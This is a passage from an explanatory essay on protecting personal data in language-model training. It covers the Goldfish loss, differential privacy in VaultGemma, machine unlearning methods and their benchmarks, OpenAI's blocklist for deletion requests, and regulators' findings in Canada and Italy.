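G is the set of tokens the program does not skip. The model still uses the skipped tokens as context for later ones, but the program never adjusts the weights to predict them. When someone tries to extract the passage, the model has to predict each skipped token without having been trained to, and a wrong prediction tends to make the rest of its output diverge from the original.

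If the program skips one token in four, a passage of 50 tokens has about 12 gaps. If the model has learned the other tokens perfectly and has a 50% chance of guessing each missing one, its chance of reproducing the whole passage is 0.5^12, or about one in 4,000. In very predictable prose, where each guess succeeds 90% of the time, the chance is 28%.

The program chooses the gaps by a fixed calculation on the preceding tokens, so every copy of a passage has the same gaps. With random gaps, the model would eventually learn the whole text from repeated copies. In a deliberately extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 Wikipedia articles, going through the set 100 times. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with the ordinary loss and none with the Goldfish loss.

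Skipping a quarter of the tokens during training protects long passages much better than short facts. If the word that reveals a diagnosis is a single token, there is a three-in-four chance that the model trains on it. When people reword a fact, the skipped tokens fall in different places, and the model can learn all of it. The developer also needs a moderate increase in text, about a third, to train on the same number of tokens.

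### Differential privacy

None of the measures so far comes with a guarantee. Differential privacy does, because it limits how much any one record can change the finished model. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, use the standard definition. A training procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person and any set S of possible results,

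Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. S could be the set of all models that reveal the woman's diagnosis. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the main limit fails. If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4. If a model trained without her record had a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the diagnosis by luck, training with her record could raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ.

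Developers achieve this by changing how the training program updates the weights:

1. The program picks a random batch of text sequences. For each one separately, it calculates the gradient, a list of the changes to the weights that would improve the model's predictions of that sequence.
2. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's total length exceeds a limit C, the program scales it down to C. With a limit of 1, an unusual passage with a gradient of length 20 keeps only a twentieth of its influence.
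3. It averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the average.
4. It updates the weights with the noisy average and starts again with a new batch.

Clipping limits how far one sequence can move the model, and the noise hides the remaining movement. The noise also obscures what the developer wants the model to learn. Larger batches reduce this problem because they spread the same amount of noise over more sequences.

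Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, has 1 billion parameters and was then the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. *VaultGemma* reports that the standard 50-token extraction test, run on about a million training passages, found no exact or near copies. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had memorized a detectable amount.

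The protection required a lot of computation. The team made 100,000 updates, each using about 518,000 sequences, or 530 million tokens. In total, the model trained on 53 trillion tokens, about four times the size of the dataset. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, VaultGemma took 3.2 × 10²³ operations, more than half as many as Chinchilla, a model 70 times its size. Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a model of the same size that it had trained without differential privacy, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

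| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Everyday social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Compared with Gemma 3, VaultGemma loses most on trivia and least on social situations, roughly as one would expect from a method that stops a model from learning things it has read only once or twice. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the loss from private training, because Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a Google announcement also titled *VaultGemma*, put private training about five years behind ordinary training.

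More computing power does not easily close the gap. McKenna and colleagues trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters with different amounts of noise and fitted a scaling law to the results. For a given computing budget, the best model trained with differential privacy was usually at least ten times smaller than the best one trained without it. Past a certain point, extra computing power hardly reduced the loss unless the developer also collected more data or accepted a larger ε. These models are much smaller than frontier models, so the law may not hold at that scale, but it predicted VaultGemma's loss to within 1%.

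No larger successor to VaultGemma seems to have appeared. Sinha's *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (June 2026) still presented it as proof that differential privacy works at production scale. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) also used VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model.

Differential privacy can also make a model less truthful. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that a privately trained model tends to make up replacements for the rare facts it failed to learn instead of leaving them out. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics, most of which were too recent to be in the model's pretraining data. They then had the model write articles from the titles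 and used software to check each claim against the original article.

Without differential privacy, 37.7% of the claims in the AI articles were correct. The figure fell to 33.8% with ε at 16 and to 31.6% with ε at 8, which was no better than the 32.9% the model scored before fine-tuning. The differences are small, and the drop at ε = 16 was not statistically significant. But human reviewers found the same pattern, and the researchers saw a larger drop in accuracy when they compared VaultGemma with ordinary Gemma models. They attribute the errors to the noise, which spreads probability over more possible next tokens, including wrong ones. Differential privacy therefore replaces the risk that a model will reveal a private person's diagnosis with the risk that it will invent one.

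### A guarantee for a sequence is not a guarantee for a person

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of about 800 words. Someone who writes on a forum for years appears in many. If a person's information is in k sequences, the guarantee weakens from ε to k × ε. For ten sequences, that is

10 × 2 = 20

and e^20 is about 485 million. Applied to the one-in-a-million chance from before, this gives a limit far above 100%, which is no limit at all. Seven sequences are already enough to reach that point. The allowance δ grows too, from about one in nine billion to almost 1% for ten sequences. Because the guarantee counts each repetition separately, a single post that the developers included seven times would use up the protection just as fast.

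These figures are the worst case the mathematics permits, and Brown and colleagues note that actual leakage is usually lower. But Google expects the protection to weaken in this way. According to Sinha and McKenna, VaultGemma essentially cannot supply a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. This lets the model answer questions about a head of government, but it also leaves a patient less protected if she has told her story in dozens of threads on the forum.

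Differential privacy can cover all of a person's writing if training treats everything they wrote as one record. McKenna and colleagues define their guarantee per person, but in their basic setup each person contributes a single sequence. Grouping text by person requires knowing who wrote what, and a web corpus has no reliable record of that. A company does know which account each user conversation came from, so differential privacy suits fine-tuning on chats better than pretraining.

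Even a differential privacy guarantee for each user doesn't protect what other people write about them. Brown and colleagues found an email in which an employee of the energy company Enron sent his wife's social security number to a colleague. Removing everything the wife ever wrote would leave the number in the data. They also reject the idea that information becomes less private as more people share it. Hundreds of members of a support group may know about someone's illness, but differential privacy protects that secret less as more of them mention it. For these reasons, they think the record, however it is defined, is the wrong unit for privacy in language. People want to protect the secret itself, and nobody can tell which text reveals it without understanding the context.

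Another weakness of using differential privacy only in fine-tuning is that it does not erase personal data the pretrained model may already have memorized. *VaultGemma* cites a warning by Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, that calling such a model "private" creates a false sense of security, because the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data.

### Models built under restraint

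Brown and colleagues propose training models only on text that people intended for the public, and adapting them to a person's private data only for that person's use. No large model fully meets that standard, but a few developers have accepted much tighter limits than their competitors.

The best-known example is Apertus, which two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. Its developers applied websites' current robots.txt files to pages that crawlers had copied in earlier years, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of that opt-out. They also masked email addresses and some other identifiers and trained with the Goldfish loss. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. It roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was a year older, on general language benchmarks but was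 weaker at mathematics and programming.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues built *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of 8 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on it, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. These performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta released in 2023.

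Both projects are now well behind the frontier, but only partly because of their restraint in using data. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has about 23 times as many parameters as Apertus and was trained on more than twice as much text. To separate the effect of restraint from the effect of a smaller budget, a developer would have to train two frontier-sized models that differed only in their data, and no developer has published such a test.

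Open licensing also does not show that the people described in a text agreed to its use, because the license comes from the author. A Wikipedia biography or a court judgment, for example, can enter an openly licensed corpus without the agreement of the person it describes.

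## Can a trained model be made to forget a person?

Filtering, masking and differential privacy have to be in place before training ends, but the woman who wrote about her multiple sclerosis may not hear of the model until after a recruiter has read about her illness. In the European Union, she can then turn to Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure, or "right to be forgotten". It lets people require a controller to erase their data in certain situations, such as when the controller no longer needs the data or has processed it unlawfully. There are exceptions, including some for research and the public interest.

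The developer can delete her post from its stored copies once it has found them all. It is less clear whether the developer must also change the model. Computer scientists often assume that Article 17 covers trained models, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that lawyers are still debating this. The answer depends partly on whether the weights contain her personal data. If the developer must change the model, it will try machine unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data, without retraining it from scratch.

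### Why deleting the post does not change the model

During training, her post contributed to a small adjustment of billions of weights. The developer cannot subtract that adjustment later, because every following step started from the altered weights. Her post therefore also affected the adjustments the program made for unrelated text. OpenAI gave much the same explanation to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial counterparts, and added that it has no record of which data changed which weights.

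OpenAI also told them that its models do not store copies of their training data. That claim is hard to reconcile with the long passages of books that researchers have recovered from commercial models.

### What counts as forgetting

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for a strict standard. Let D be the training data, F the part to be forgotten and R everything else. Unlearning is exact if

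distribution of Unlearn(model trained on D, F) = distribution of Train(R)

The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. Exact unlearning is rarely possible for large models, so most researchers allow a small difference in either the weights or the model's behavior. One version uses ε and δ from differential privacy and requires the unlearned and retrained models to be about equally likely to show any given result.

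Much of the research uses a weaker standard, which counts information as forgotten if the model no longer gives it when asked. Yoon and his co-authors call this suppression. A model that refuses every question about the woman meets the weaker standard but not the strict one, since a model that had never seen her post would treat her name like any other unfamiliar name. A model retrained without her post would meet the strict standard, but it might still reveal her diagnosis if another forum member had mentioned it.

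A developer can also easily meet the strict standard without protecting her. The original model already behaves almost exactly like one trained without her post when averaged over all the questions people ask, so a developer could leave the weights unchanged and still fall within a generous tolerance. The comparison has to use prompts about her to protect her.

### Retraining all or part of the model

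The surest method is to delete the post and train a new model from scratch. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, the usual estimate gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

or about 20 times as many as VaultGemma took. A developer could collect many requests and handle them in one training run, but then people would have to wait. California gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, which they can extend to 90.

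Developers replace their models fairly often. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025. Leaving a person's post out of the next training corpus therefore erases it slowly, provided the developer also finds and removes the replies that quote it. This doesn't help with models whose weights other people have downloaded.

*Machine Unlearning* (2019) proposed a way to retrain less, called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated":

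1. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and each shard into slices.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, adding one slice at a time and saving the weights before each addition. The models exchange no information during training.
3. To answer a question, the system asks all the models and combines their answers.
4. When someone requests deletion, the developer removes the record, goes back to the weights it saved before adding that slice, and retrains only that one model from there.

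With 20 shards, deleting one record means retraining on at most 5% of the data. The savings disappear quickly as requests accumulate. If the records to be deleted are scattered at random, the expected share of shards affected by k records is

1 − (1 − 1/20)^k

which is 92% for 50 records. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) likewise lists simultaneous requests to several shards among SISA's limitations. The woman's signature, repeated under hundreds of posts, could affect every shard on its own, unless the developer had kept each website's pages together.

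Sharding would also make a frontier model worse. Each of the 20 models would learn from 0.75 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, which raises the text penalty in Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law from 0.07 to 0.17. Combining the models' answers might recover some of that loss, but the developer would have to run 20 models for every reply. A developer also cannot add sharding to a model it has already trained.

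Another approach is to record the training run and replay it without the deleted text. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, logged the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rate at every step. To delete an example, the system returns to a checkpoint from before that example first appeared and repeats the training from there, with a blank in the example's place. In a test on Pythia 2.8B that deleted a random 5% of the examples, the replayed model matched one trained separately without them in all 2,775,208,960 parameters.

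No other method here has such strong evidence, but it works only if the developer prepared for it before training. The tests covered stretches of further training on a single processor, while frontier developers use thousands at once. Scattered requests again take a lot of computation, because the developer has to replay the run from the earliest deleted example. If k deleted examples fall at random points in a run, the earliest comes on average 1/(k + 1) of the way through, so the developer has to replay about half the run for one example and about 99% of it for 99 examples.

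### Adjusting the weights afterwards

Most recent research tries to avoid retraining by making a short series of corrections to the finished model. The simplest correction is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make a passage less probable. To protect everything else, developers usually train on other text at the same time and minimize

λ × (loss on text to keep) − (loss on text to forget)

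where λ sets how much weight to give the text they want to keep. The loss on the forgotten text has no upper limit. It keeps growing as the probability of the passage falls from one in a thousand to one in a million and beyond, so the program has no reason to stop and can wreck the model's general command of language.

Preference methods for unlearning train the model to rank the unwanted answer low. In negative preference optimization (NPO), the training updates shrink once the model has become much less likely than the original model to give that answer. Other versions also supply a preferred answer, such as "I don't know".

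A third family of methods changes the model's internal representations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. One such method, RMU, pushes these numbers in a random direction when the model processes text it is supposed to forget, so that the later stages of the computation receive little useful information.

These methods need an example of what the model should forget. To remove the woman's post from the weights, the developer would first have to find it and train on it again, which is further processing of her health data.

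### How researchers test unlearning

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test. It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget some of the authors. Since the authors do not exist, the model cannot have read about them elsewhere, and researchers can train a comparison model that never saw the ones to be forgotten with little compute. None of the methods Maini and colleagues tried was effective.

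TOFU's main score follows the intent of the strict standard because it compares how the unlearned and retrained models divide probability between right and wrong answers. According to Yoon and his co-authors, several later papers dropped the comparison with a retrained model and only counted how often the right answer failed to appear.

*MUSE* (2024) tests unlearning on news articles and books. It checks whether the model still repeats passages word for word, whether it can still answer questions about the facts in them, and whether an outsider can tell that they were once in its training data. It also measures how useful the model remains, and how well the unlearning method handles larger amounts of text and successive requests. GPT-4 wrote the factual questions, which should be impossible to answer without having read the excerpt.

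In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) combined these benchmarks in one system and tested the scoring methods. They trained 30 models with the information and 30 without it, then checked how well each score distinguished the two groups. A common measure of word overlap with the correct answer scored only 0.79, where guessing would give 0.5. The most reliable score overall measures how much of an answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest. Dorna and colleagues also cite work in which rewording the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold.

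They then compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU. The table shows four of them. Higher numbers mean more forgetting, better privacy and a more useful model.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SimNPO, a simpler form of NPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
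| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| GradDiff, gradient ascent with text to keep | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 |

The retrained model scores only 0.31 on forgetting, because a model can get some answers partly right without having seen them. GradDiff scores three times as high but provides almost no privacy. It does so badly on questions about the forgotten authors that an outsider can tell something was removed. If one of them were a real person, this would reveal that she had been in the training data and had asked to be taken out.

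SimNPO comes closest to the retrained model, but Dorna and colleagues warn that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings. Later results support this warning. Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026) tested eleven methods in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* and found that NPO resisted leakage well but damaged the knowledge it was supposed to keep, nearly the opposite of its scores in the table. They used different models and measures, so a developer should not choose a method based on one benchmark.

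### Forgotten text that comes back

Even a method that scores well may only have made the information harder to reach. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) had a 6-billion-parameter model unlearn a set of research abstracts and computer code. One version of gradient ascent lowered the model's accuracy on this text from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. A single round of further training on the same text brought accuracy back to about 77%.

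Recovering forgotten information by training the model on the same text again is weaker evidence of failed unlearning than it seems, because a model that had never seen the text would also have learned from it. Dorna and colleagues allow for this by comparing unlearned models with one retrained without the text, and many of the unlearned models recovered the information faster. Xu and colleagues also found that further training on other text, even if unrelated, could bring back some of what was lost, though more slowly. That is more worrying for developers, who routinely continue training their models after release.

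Compression can have the same effect. Companies often make a model cheaper to run by rounding each weight to one of 16 values, which takes four bits of storage. According to *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), unlearning typically changes each weight of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by around 0.000001, while the rounding steps are about 0.00084 wide. A change that small would move only about one weight in 840 to a different rounded value. The others round to the same values as before unlearning, so the compressed model behaves much like the model before unlearning. The paper cites an earlier study in which up to 83% of the forgotten information returned.

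In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on a Llama model of the same size. Rounding the model's weights to eight bits did no harm, but rounding them to four brought back forgotten content in models that had passed their checks before compression. No method combined thorough forgetting, a useful model and resistance to compression. When they tuned a method until it survived compression, the model's accuracy collapsed on the knowledge it was meant to keep.

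Some newer methods hold up better. *Forgetting That Sticks* traces which parts of the model produce the unwanted answer and sets a minimum size for the changes it makes there, so that rounding cannot cancel them. It reports meeting all four of its requirements at once, which no earlier method in its comparison did. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) also aims for robustness by changing only selected layers of the model. However, a minimum size for changes does not by itself prevent the model from recovering the information in later training. Xu and colleagues found one case of targeted forgetting that seemed irreversible, but they consider such results exceptionally hard to achieve.

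### One request after another

Benchmarks usually test a single deletion, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would receive a steady stream of requests. Xu and colleagues simulated this with 6 to 100 successive requests, applying each to the model left by the one before. Gradient ascent often ruined the model's performance on both the forgotten text and everything else. In some of these cases further training restored both, so the model had temporarily lost its general abilities without the text being erased. With more requests or larger changes to the weights, the damage could be permanent. NPO did better, with only a mild decline after six requests, but that decline was also easy to reverse.

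Training a model to forget something is especially likely to damage related knowledge because nobody can say exactly where one fact ends and another begins. Yoon and his co-authors ask whether a model made to forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital. Training a model to forget the woman's post may also weaken what it knows about fatigue in multiple sclerosis, or about other people with her surname. Including such facts in the text the model is trained to retain would help, but the developer has to think of them in advance.

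A deletion request also raises a question of proof, since the woman cannot inspect the weights. Tiwary and colleagues therefore added a fourth test to forgetting, retention and leakage, which is whether the provider can produce evidence that it deleted the data. For each answer, it compares the original model with the unlearned one:

gap = average over tokens of (log probability under the original − log probability under the unlearned model)

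The gap should be large for deleted data and close to zero for everything else. None of the eleven methods passed all four tests. Several failed only the retention test, and one failed only the leakage test.

To fix this, the team first trains the unlearned model until the gap on deleted data reaches 6, which makes each token about 400 times less probable than before. The original model then drafts each answer. If the gap shows that a draft contains deleted information, the system discards it and drafts another with the offending words blocked. Average scores for forgetting and retention rose from about 0.75 to about 0.90, although retention still fell short of a retrained model's.

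These are among the best results so far, but they depend on keeping the original model in use, with the unlearned model acting as a filter. The woman's data remains in the weights that generate the answers, so the system has not unlearned anything by the strict definition.

### What would remain if unlearning worked

Bogen and colleagues argue that even perfect removal would not do what policymakers expect. Removing data from a model and keeping information out of its answers are separate goals, and achieving one does not guarantee the other. They give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. Its developers left out Disney's own images of Mickey Mouse, but the model can still draw him because its training data included photographs people took of him at Disney World.

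Information about a private person can return in similar ways. Even if a developer retrains a model without anything the woman wrote, the training data may still include another patient's post that mentions her. If a user supplies enough details about her, the model may also infer her illness from what it has learned about similar people. A user may also paste her post into the prompt, and the model can then discuss it. An assistant with web search can find the post without the user's help.

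Some of these cases are weak objections to unlearning as a response to a deletion request. If she complains that the developer used her post without permission, removing it resolves that, whatever the model later infers from other sources. If she objects to recruiters learning about her illness, removal is the wrong remedy, and keeping the information out of the model's answers matters more. Bogen and colleagues accept that the right remedy depends on the reason for the request.

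EU law has accepted imperfect suppression before. In a 2019 case, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove certain links from the results of searches for a person's name in its European versions. Google did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. Where necessary, it also had to take measures that would "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people in the EU from reaching those links through such a search. Searching for someone's name is very close to what the recruiter did.

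The precedent fits a language model less well when the model has memorized the information. Google only linked to other organizations' pages, while a developer whose model weights contain a diagnosis holds the diagnosis itself. Under contextual integrity, blocking the answer to the recruiter may be enough, because it stops the inappropriate flow of information. Data minimization also requires the developer to have a reason for keeping the diagnosis.

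The EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping take a middle position, accepting filters for now. When special category data appears in a model's output, the developer must immediately stop the model from producing it, for instance with stronger filters or by restricting certain prompts. In the longer term, the developer should consider unlearning, which the board says may become an alternative to filters or retraining if it can one day guarantee the deletion of specific data.

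### What OpenAI does with a deletion request

OpenAI does not claim to make its models forget people. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) records the company's position that "untraining" a model is not currently feasible, which is a fair assessment given the research.

When someone asks OpenAI to remove personal information, the company first checks that the information belongs to that person. It also considers whether the person is a public figure, generally by looking for a Wikipedia page, and may refuse to remove things that are part of a celebrity's public persona. If it grants the request, it adds identifying details such as the person's name to a blocklist. One filter checks what users type and another checks what ChatGPT is about to answer, and the system withholds the answer if either finds a match. OpenAI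 also filters the details out of future training runs. For public figures, it can now block a single fact and leave the rest available.

A blocklist is outside the model's weights and leaves them unchanged, so it can take effect quickly, doesn't damage other knowledge, and survives compression and further training. In those respects it is better than most unlearning methods. But it protects only people OpenAI can identify with certainty. A filter that looks for the woman's name would also miss a question about "the teacher with twins who posts on the MS forum".

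Canadian law gives people no explicit right to deletion, but they can withdraw consent, and organizations may not keep data longer than necessary. The federal commissioner found that OpenAI had fallen short for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After the company introduced its masking tool and more precise blocking, the commissioner accepted that people now have an adequate way to request deletion. The investigators had too little evidence to judge how well OpenAI decides who is a public figure, and they did not report how many requests fail because the company cannot verify them.

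### The list of people to forget

Bogen and colleagues note that an operator may have to retain the information it wants to suppress, because a filter cannot recognize something it has no record of. If OpenAI grants the woman's request, it will have to put her name in a new file, a blocklist, and keep it there for as long as any model or archive might contain her post. That could be a very long time, given how far back Common Crawl's archive goes.

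A filter needs more personal data to block answers more precisely. If it has only a woman's name, it also blocks answers about everyone who shares that name. To tell her apart from the others, it needs her town or employer, and to block only information about an illness she had, it needs some record of the illness. If the filter's list leaked, it could also do harm by identifying people who wanted something kept out of ChatGPT. Even without a leak, a recruiter who gets an answer about every applicant but one may guess that she asked for the block.

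Minimization does not forbid such a list, because the list has a specific purpose that requires the name in a way that training never did. The developer should keep only the details the filter uses and use the list for nothing else. It could also store a coded fingerprint of each name instead of the name. That would make a stolen list harder to read, but an intruder could compute the fingerprints of common names and look for matches. The filter would also miss misspellings and nicknames unless the developer had stored their fingerprints too.

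## What have privacy regulators found and ordered?

A blocklist protects only the people who ask, whereas a privacy regulator can examine the whole corpus and decide whether the developer should have collected it. Regulators in Canada, Italy and Ireland have intervened against frontier developers, but they have said little about how much data is too much. They also disagree about what should happen to a model that was trained unlawfully.

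### Canada accepts the purpose and rejects the amount

The most detailed findings on the amount of data come from Canada. In April 2023 the federal privacy commissioner began investigating a complaint that OpenAI had used someone's personal data without consent. A month later, the commissioner replaced that investigation with a joint one by the federal office and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. Their findings, published on 6 May 2026, cover GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind the early versions of ChatGPT.

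OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners that more than 99% of the pretraining data, which ran to trillions of words, was text from publicly accessible websites. The rest was licensed text, though the regulators could not verify its share. OpenAI said its goal was to collect a large and varied body of language, and that the personal data in it was incidental. The regulators accepted that the company had not set out to collect personal data. But they rejected the word "incidental" because the text contained so much personal data, including medical details, opinions on sensitive subjects and information about children.

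The regulators then asked whether OpenAI had a legitimate need, whether its use of the data met that need effectively, whether it could have met the need with less intrusion on privacy at a comparable cost, and whether the harm to privacy was proportionate to the benefits. OpenAI passed the first two parts of this test. Quebec's regulator accepted that a model has to be trained on ordinary sentences containing personal data to learn how such data fits into language, partly so that it can recognize and refuse requests for private information.

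OpenAI failed the other two. It had argued that its processing was not intrusive, because it doesn't index the text by person or build profiles, and that no less intrusive method could produce a highly capable model. After seeing the regulators' preliminary findings, OpenAI told them that it now masks private individuals' identifiers before training. Citing this change, the regulators concluded that, "with innovation and forethought", OpenAI could have trained the earlier models less intrusively at a comparable cost and with comparable results.

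This reasoning relies on hindsight. A tool that OpenAI developed years later does not show that it could have built one in time for GPT-3.5, and a company might hesitate to improve its safeguards if regulators treat improvements as proof of an earlier breach. The findings contain better evidence for the same conclusion. When OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it was already using another company's filter to remove identifiers from users' conversations, but it did not mask identifiers in the web text. That filter missed many identifiers, and the web corpus was far larger, but even the old method of searching for patterns would have removed some personal data.

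In assessing proportionality, the regulators listed the risk that a model would reveal private information, the risk that the stored corpus would be breached, and people's loss of control over what they had posted. They added that people who learn of such risks may become less willing to speak openly online. OpenAI replied that any personal information in ChatGPT's answers most likely came from many web pages rather than one, which fits the research on memorization. The regulators accepted that this reduced the risk somewhat, but noted that a widely repeated claim can still be false.

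The regulators reached the opposite conclusion about OpenAI's use of ChatGPT conversations for fine-tuning. OpenAI had used only a small subset of these conversations, separated them from users' accounts, filtered out some identifiers and let account holders opt out. The regulators found this use necessary and proportionate, even though the filter could leave sensitive opinions in the text.

The regulators accepted OpenAI's use of conversations but not its use of web text, even though conversations tend to be more private, because of differences in safeguards as well as volume. They never specified how many words OpenAI could have used, and the remedy they accepted removes identifiers from the corpus without requiring a smaller one. Under that remedy, OpenAI could still train on the forum post about multiple sclerosis if it masked the author's name.

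### Why two provinces consider the case unresolved

All four regulators found that OpenAI had trained the models without valid consent, but they disagreed about whether its new safeguards were enough. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* gives these outcomes:

| Regulator | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Federal | Conditionally resolved |
| Quebec | Conditionally resolved on purpose, individual rights and accountability, but unresolved on consent |
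| British Columbia | Unresolved, because the scraping did not meet the province's consent rules |
| Alberta | Unresolved, for the same reason |

Canadian privacy law generally requires consent and has no general exception for legitimate interest like the one in the GDPR. OpenAI relied on implied consent. It cited an Alberta court's finding, in a case about the facial recognition company Clearview AI, that people who post online without privacy settings expect search engines to index their posts. The regulators replied that a search engine leads people to existing pages, while ChatGPT was a new kind of service that generated its own text. They said that people who had posted years or decades earlier could not have expected such a service, and that many people described in online text had not posted it themselves.

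For later models, however, the federal commissioner accepted that OpenAI may rely on implied consent where it has "significantly and meaningfully mitigated" the risk to privacy. The commissioner's reasons were that people are now more likely to know roughly how developers train AI models, and that OpenAI reduces the risk through masking and by training its models to refuse requests for private information.

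The argument from changing expectations is troubling because OpenAI helped create the expectation that now benefits it. Contextual integrity has the same problem with norms that suit the powerful. Better public knowledge also doesn't help someone who wrote a forum post in 2012. The commissioner acknowledged that future training data would probably still include old posts and posts by third parties, but accepted that these might make up only a small part of the data.

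The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta could not apply this reasoning, because their laws define unstated consent more narrowly. Broadly, a person must either have voluntarily given the information to the organization for that purpose, or have received notice and a reasonable chance to decline. The woman on the forum shared her post with other patients, and OpenAI never notified her. Neither law lets a company rely on new public expectations or better safeguards in place of consent.

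Minimization therefore cannot fully solve OpenAI's consent problem in those provinces. Masking helps to the extent that the remaining text no longer identifies anyone, but every filter misses some identifiers, and the people they identify haven't consented. Both regulators acknowledged OpenAI's efforts and declined to decide whether its newer models comply.

OpenAI also argued to Quebec's regulator that it did not need consent because its training data was covered by an exception for journalistic, historical and genealogical material. The regulator accepted this for some sources, such as licensed news, but not for the web in general. It also refused to treat ChatGPT's output as journalism, because the models answer individuals' questions by statistical means, without regard to what matters to a community.

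The federal, British Columbia and Alberta offices also found that the data of any specific individual is useful but not integral to OpenAI's service, so the company has to give people a choice. This is sensible, since a developer can honor one person's objection without giving up the whole collection. However, the choice is of little use to people who don't know that the collection includes their data.

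### What OpenAI agreed to in Canada

OpenAI maintained that it complied with Canadian law in most respects. It also argued that the regulators had no authority over anything it did before it released ChatGPT in Canada on 30 November 2022, since it had no office or staff there. The regulators rejected this argument because OpenAI had used data from Canadian sources to build a product it then sold to Canadians, and because it still held the data and was using it for training.

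The company nevertheless agreed that within three months it would warn people using ChatGPT without an account that it may train on their chats and that they should not share sensitive information. Within six months, it was to make its data exports easier to understand and test whether its models refuse to give the names and birth dates of public figures' young relatives. It must also confirm that it protects datasets retired from active use, and regularly review whether to keep them. OpenAI must report to the regulators every quarter until it has met all its commitments.

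None of the commitments in the *Backgrounder* requires OpenAI to delete the text it collected for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The company now has formal retention schedules, and the masking tool limits what new models can learn from old text. But if the original collection was too broad, the principle of storage limitation would seem to call for deleting the excess text as well as protecting it.

### Italy's fine and its annulment

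At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train the models, and it objected that OpenAI did not adequately inform the people whose data it collected or check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month. It restored the service after publishing more information, adding an age check and giving people a way to object to the use of their data for training.

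In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had violated its transparency duties and had failed to report a data breach. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed.

A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, without ruling on the merits. Under the GDPR, a company with its main establishment in an EU country deals chiefly with that country's data protection authority. OpenAI set up its main EU establishment in Ireland in February 2024, after the conduct in question but before the fine.

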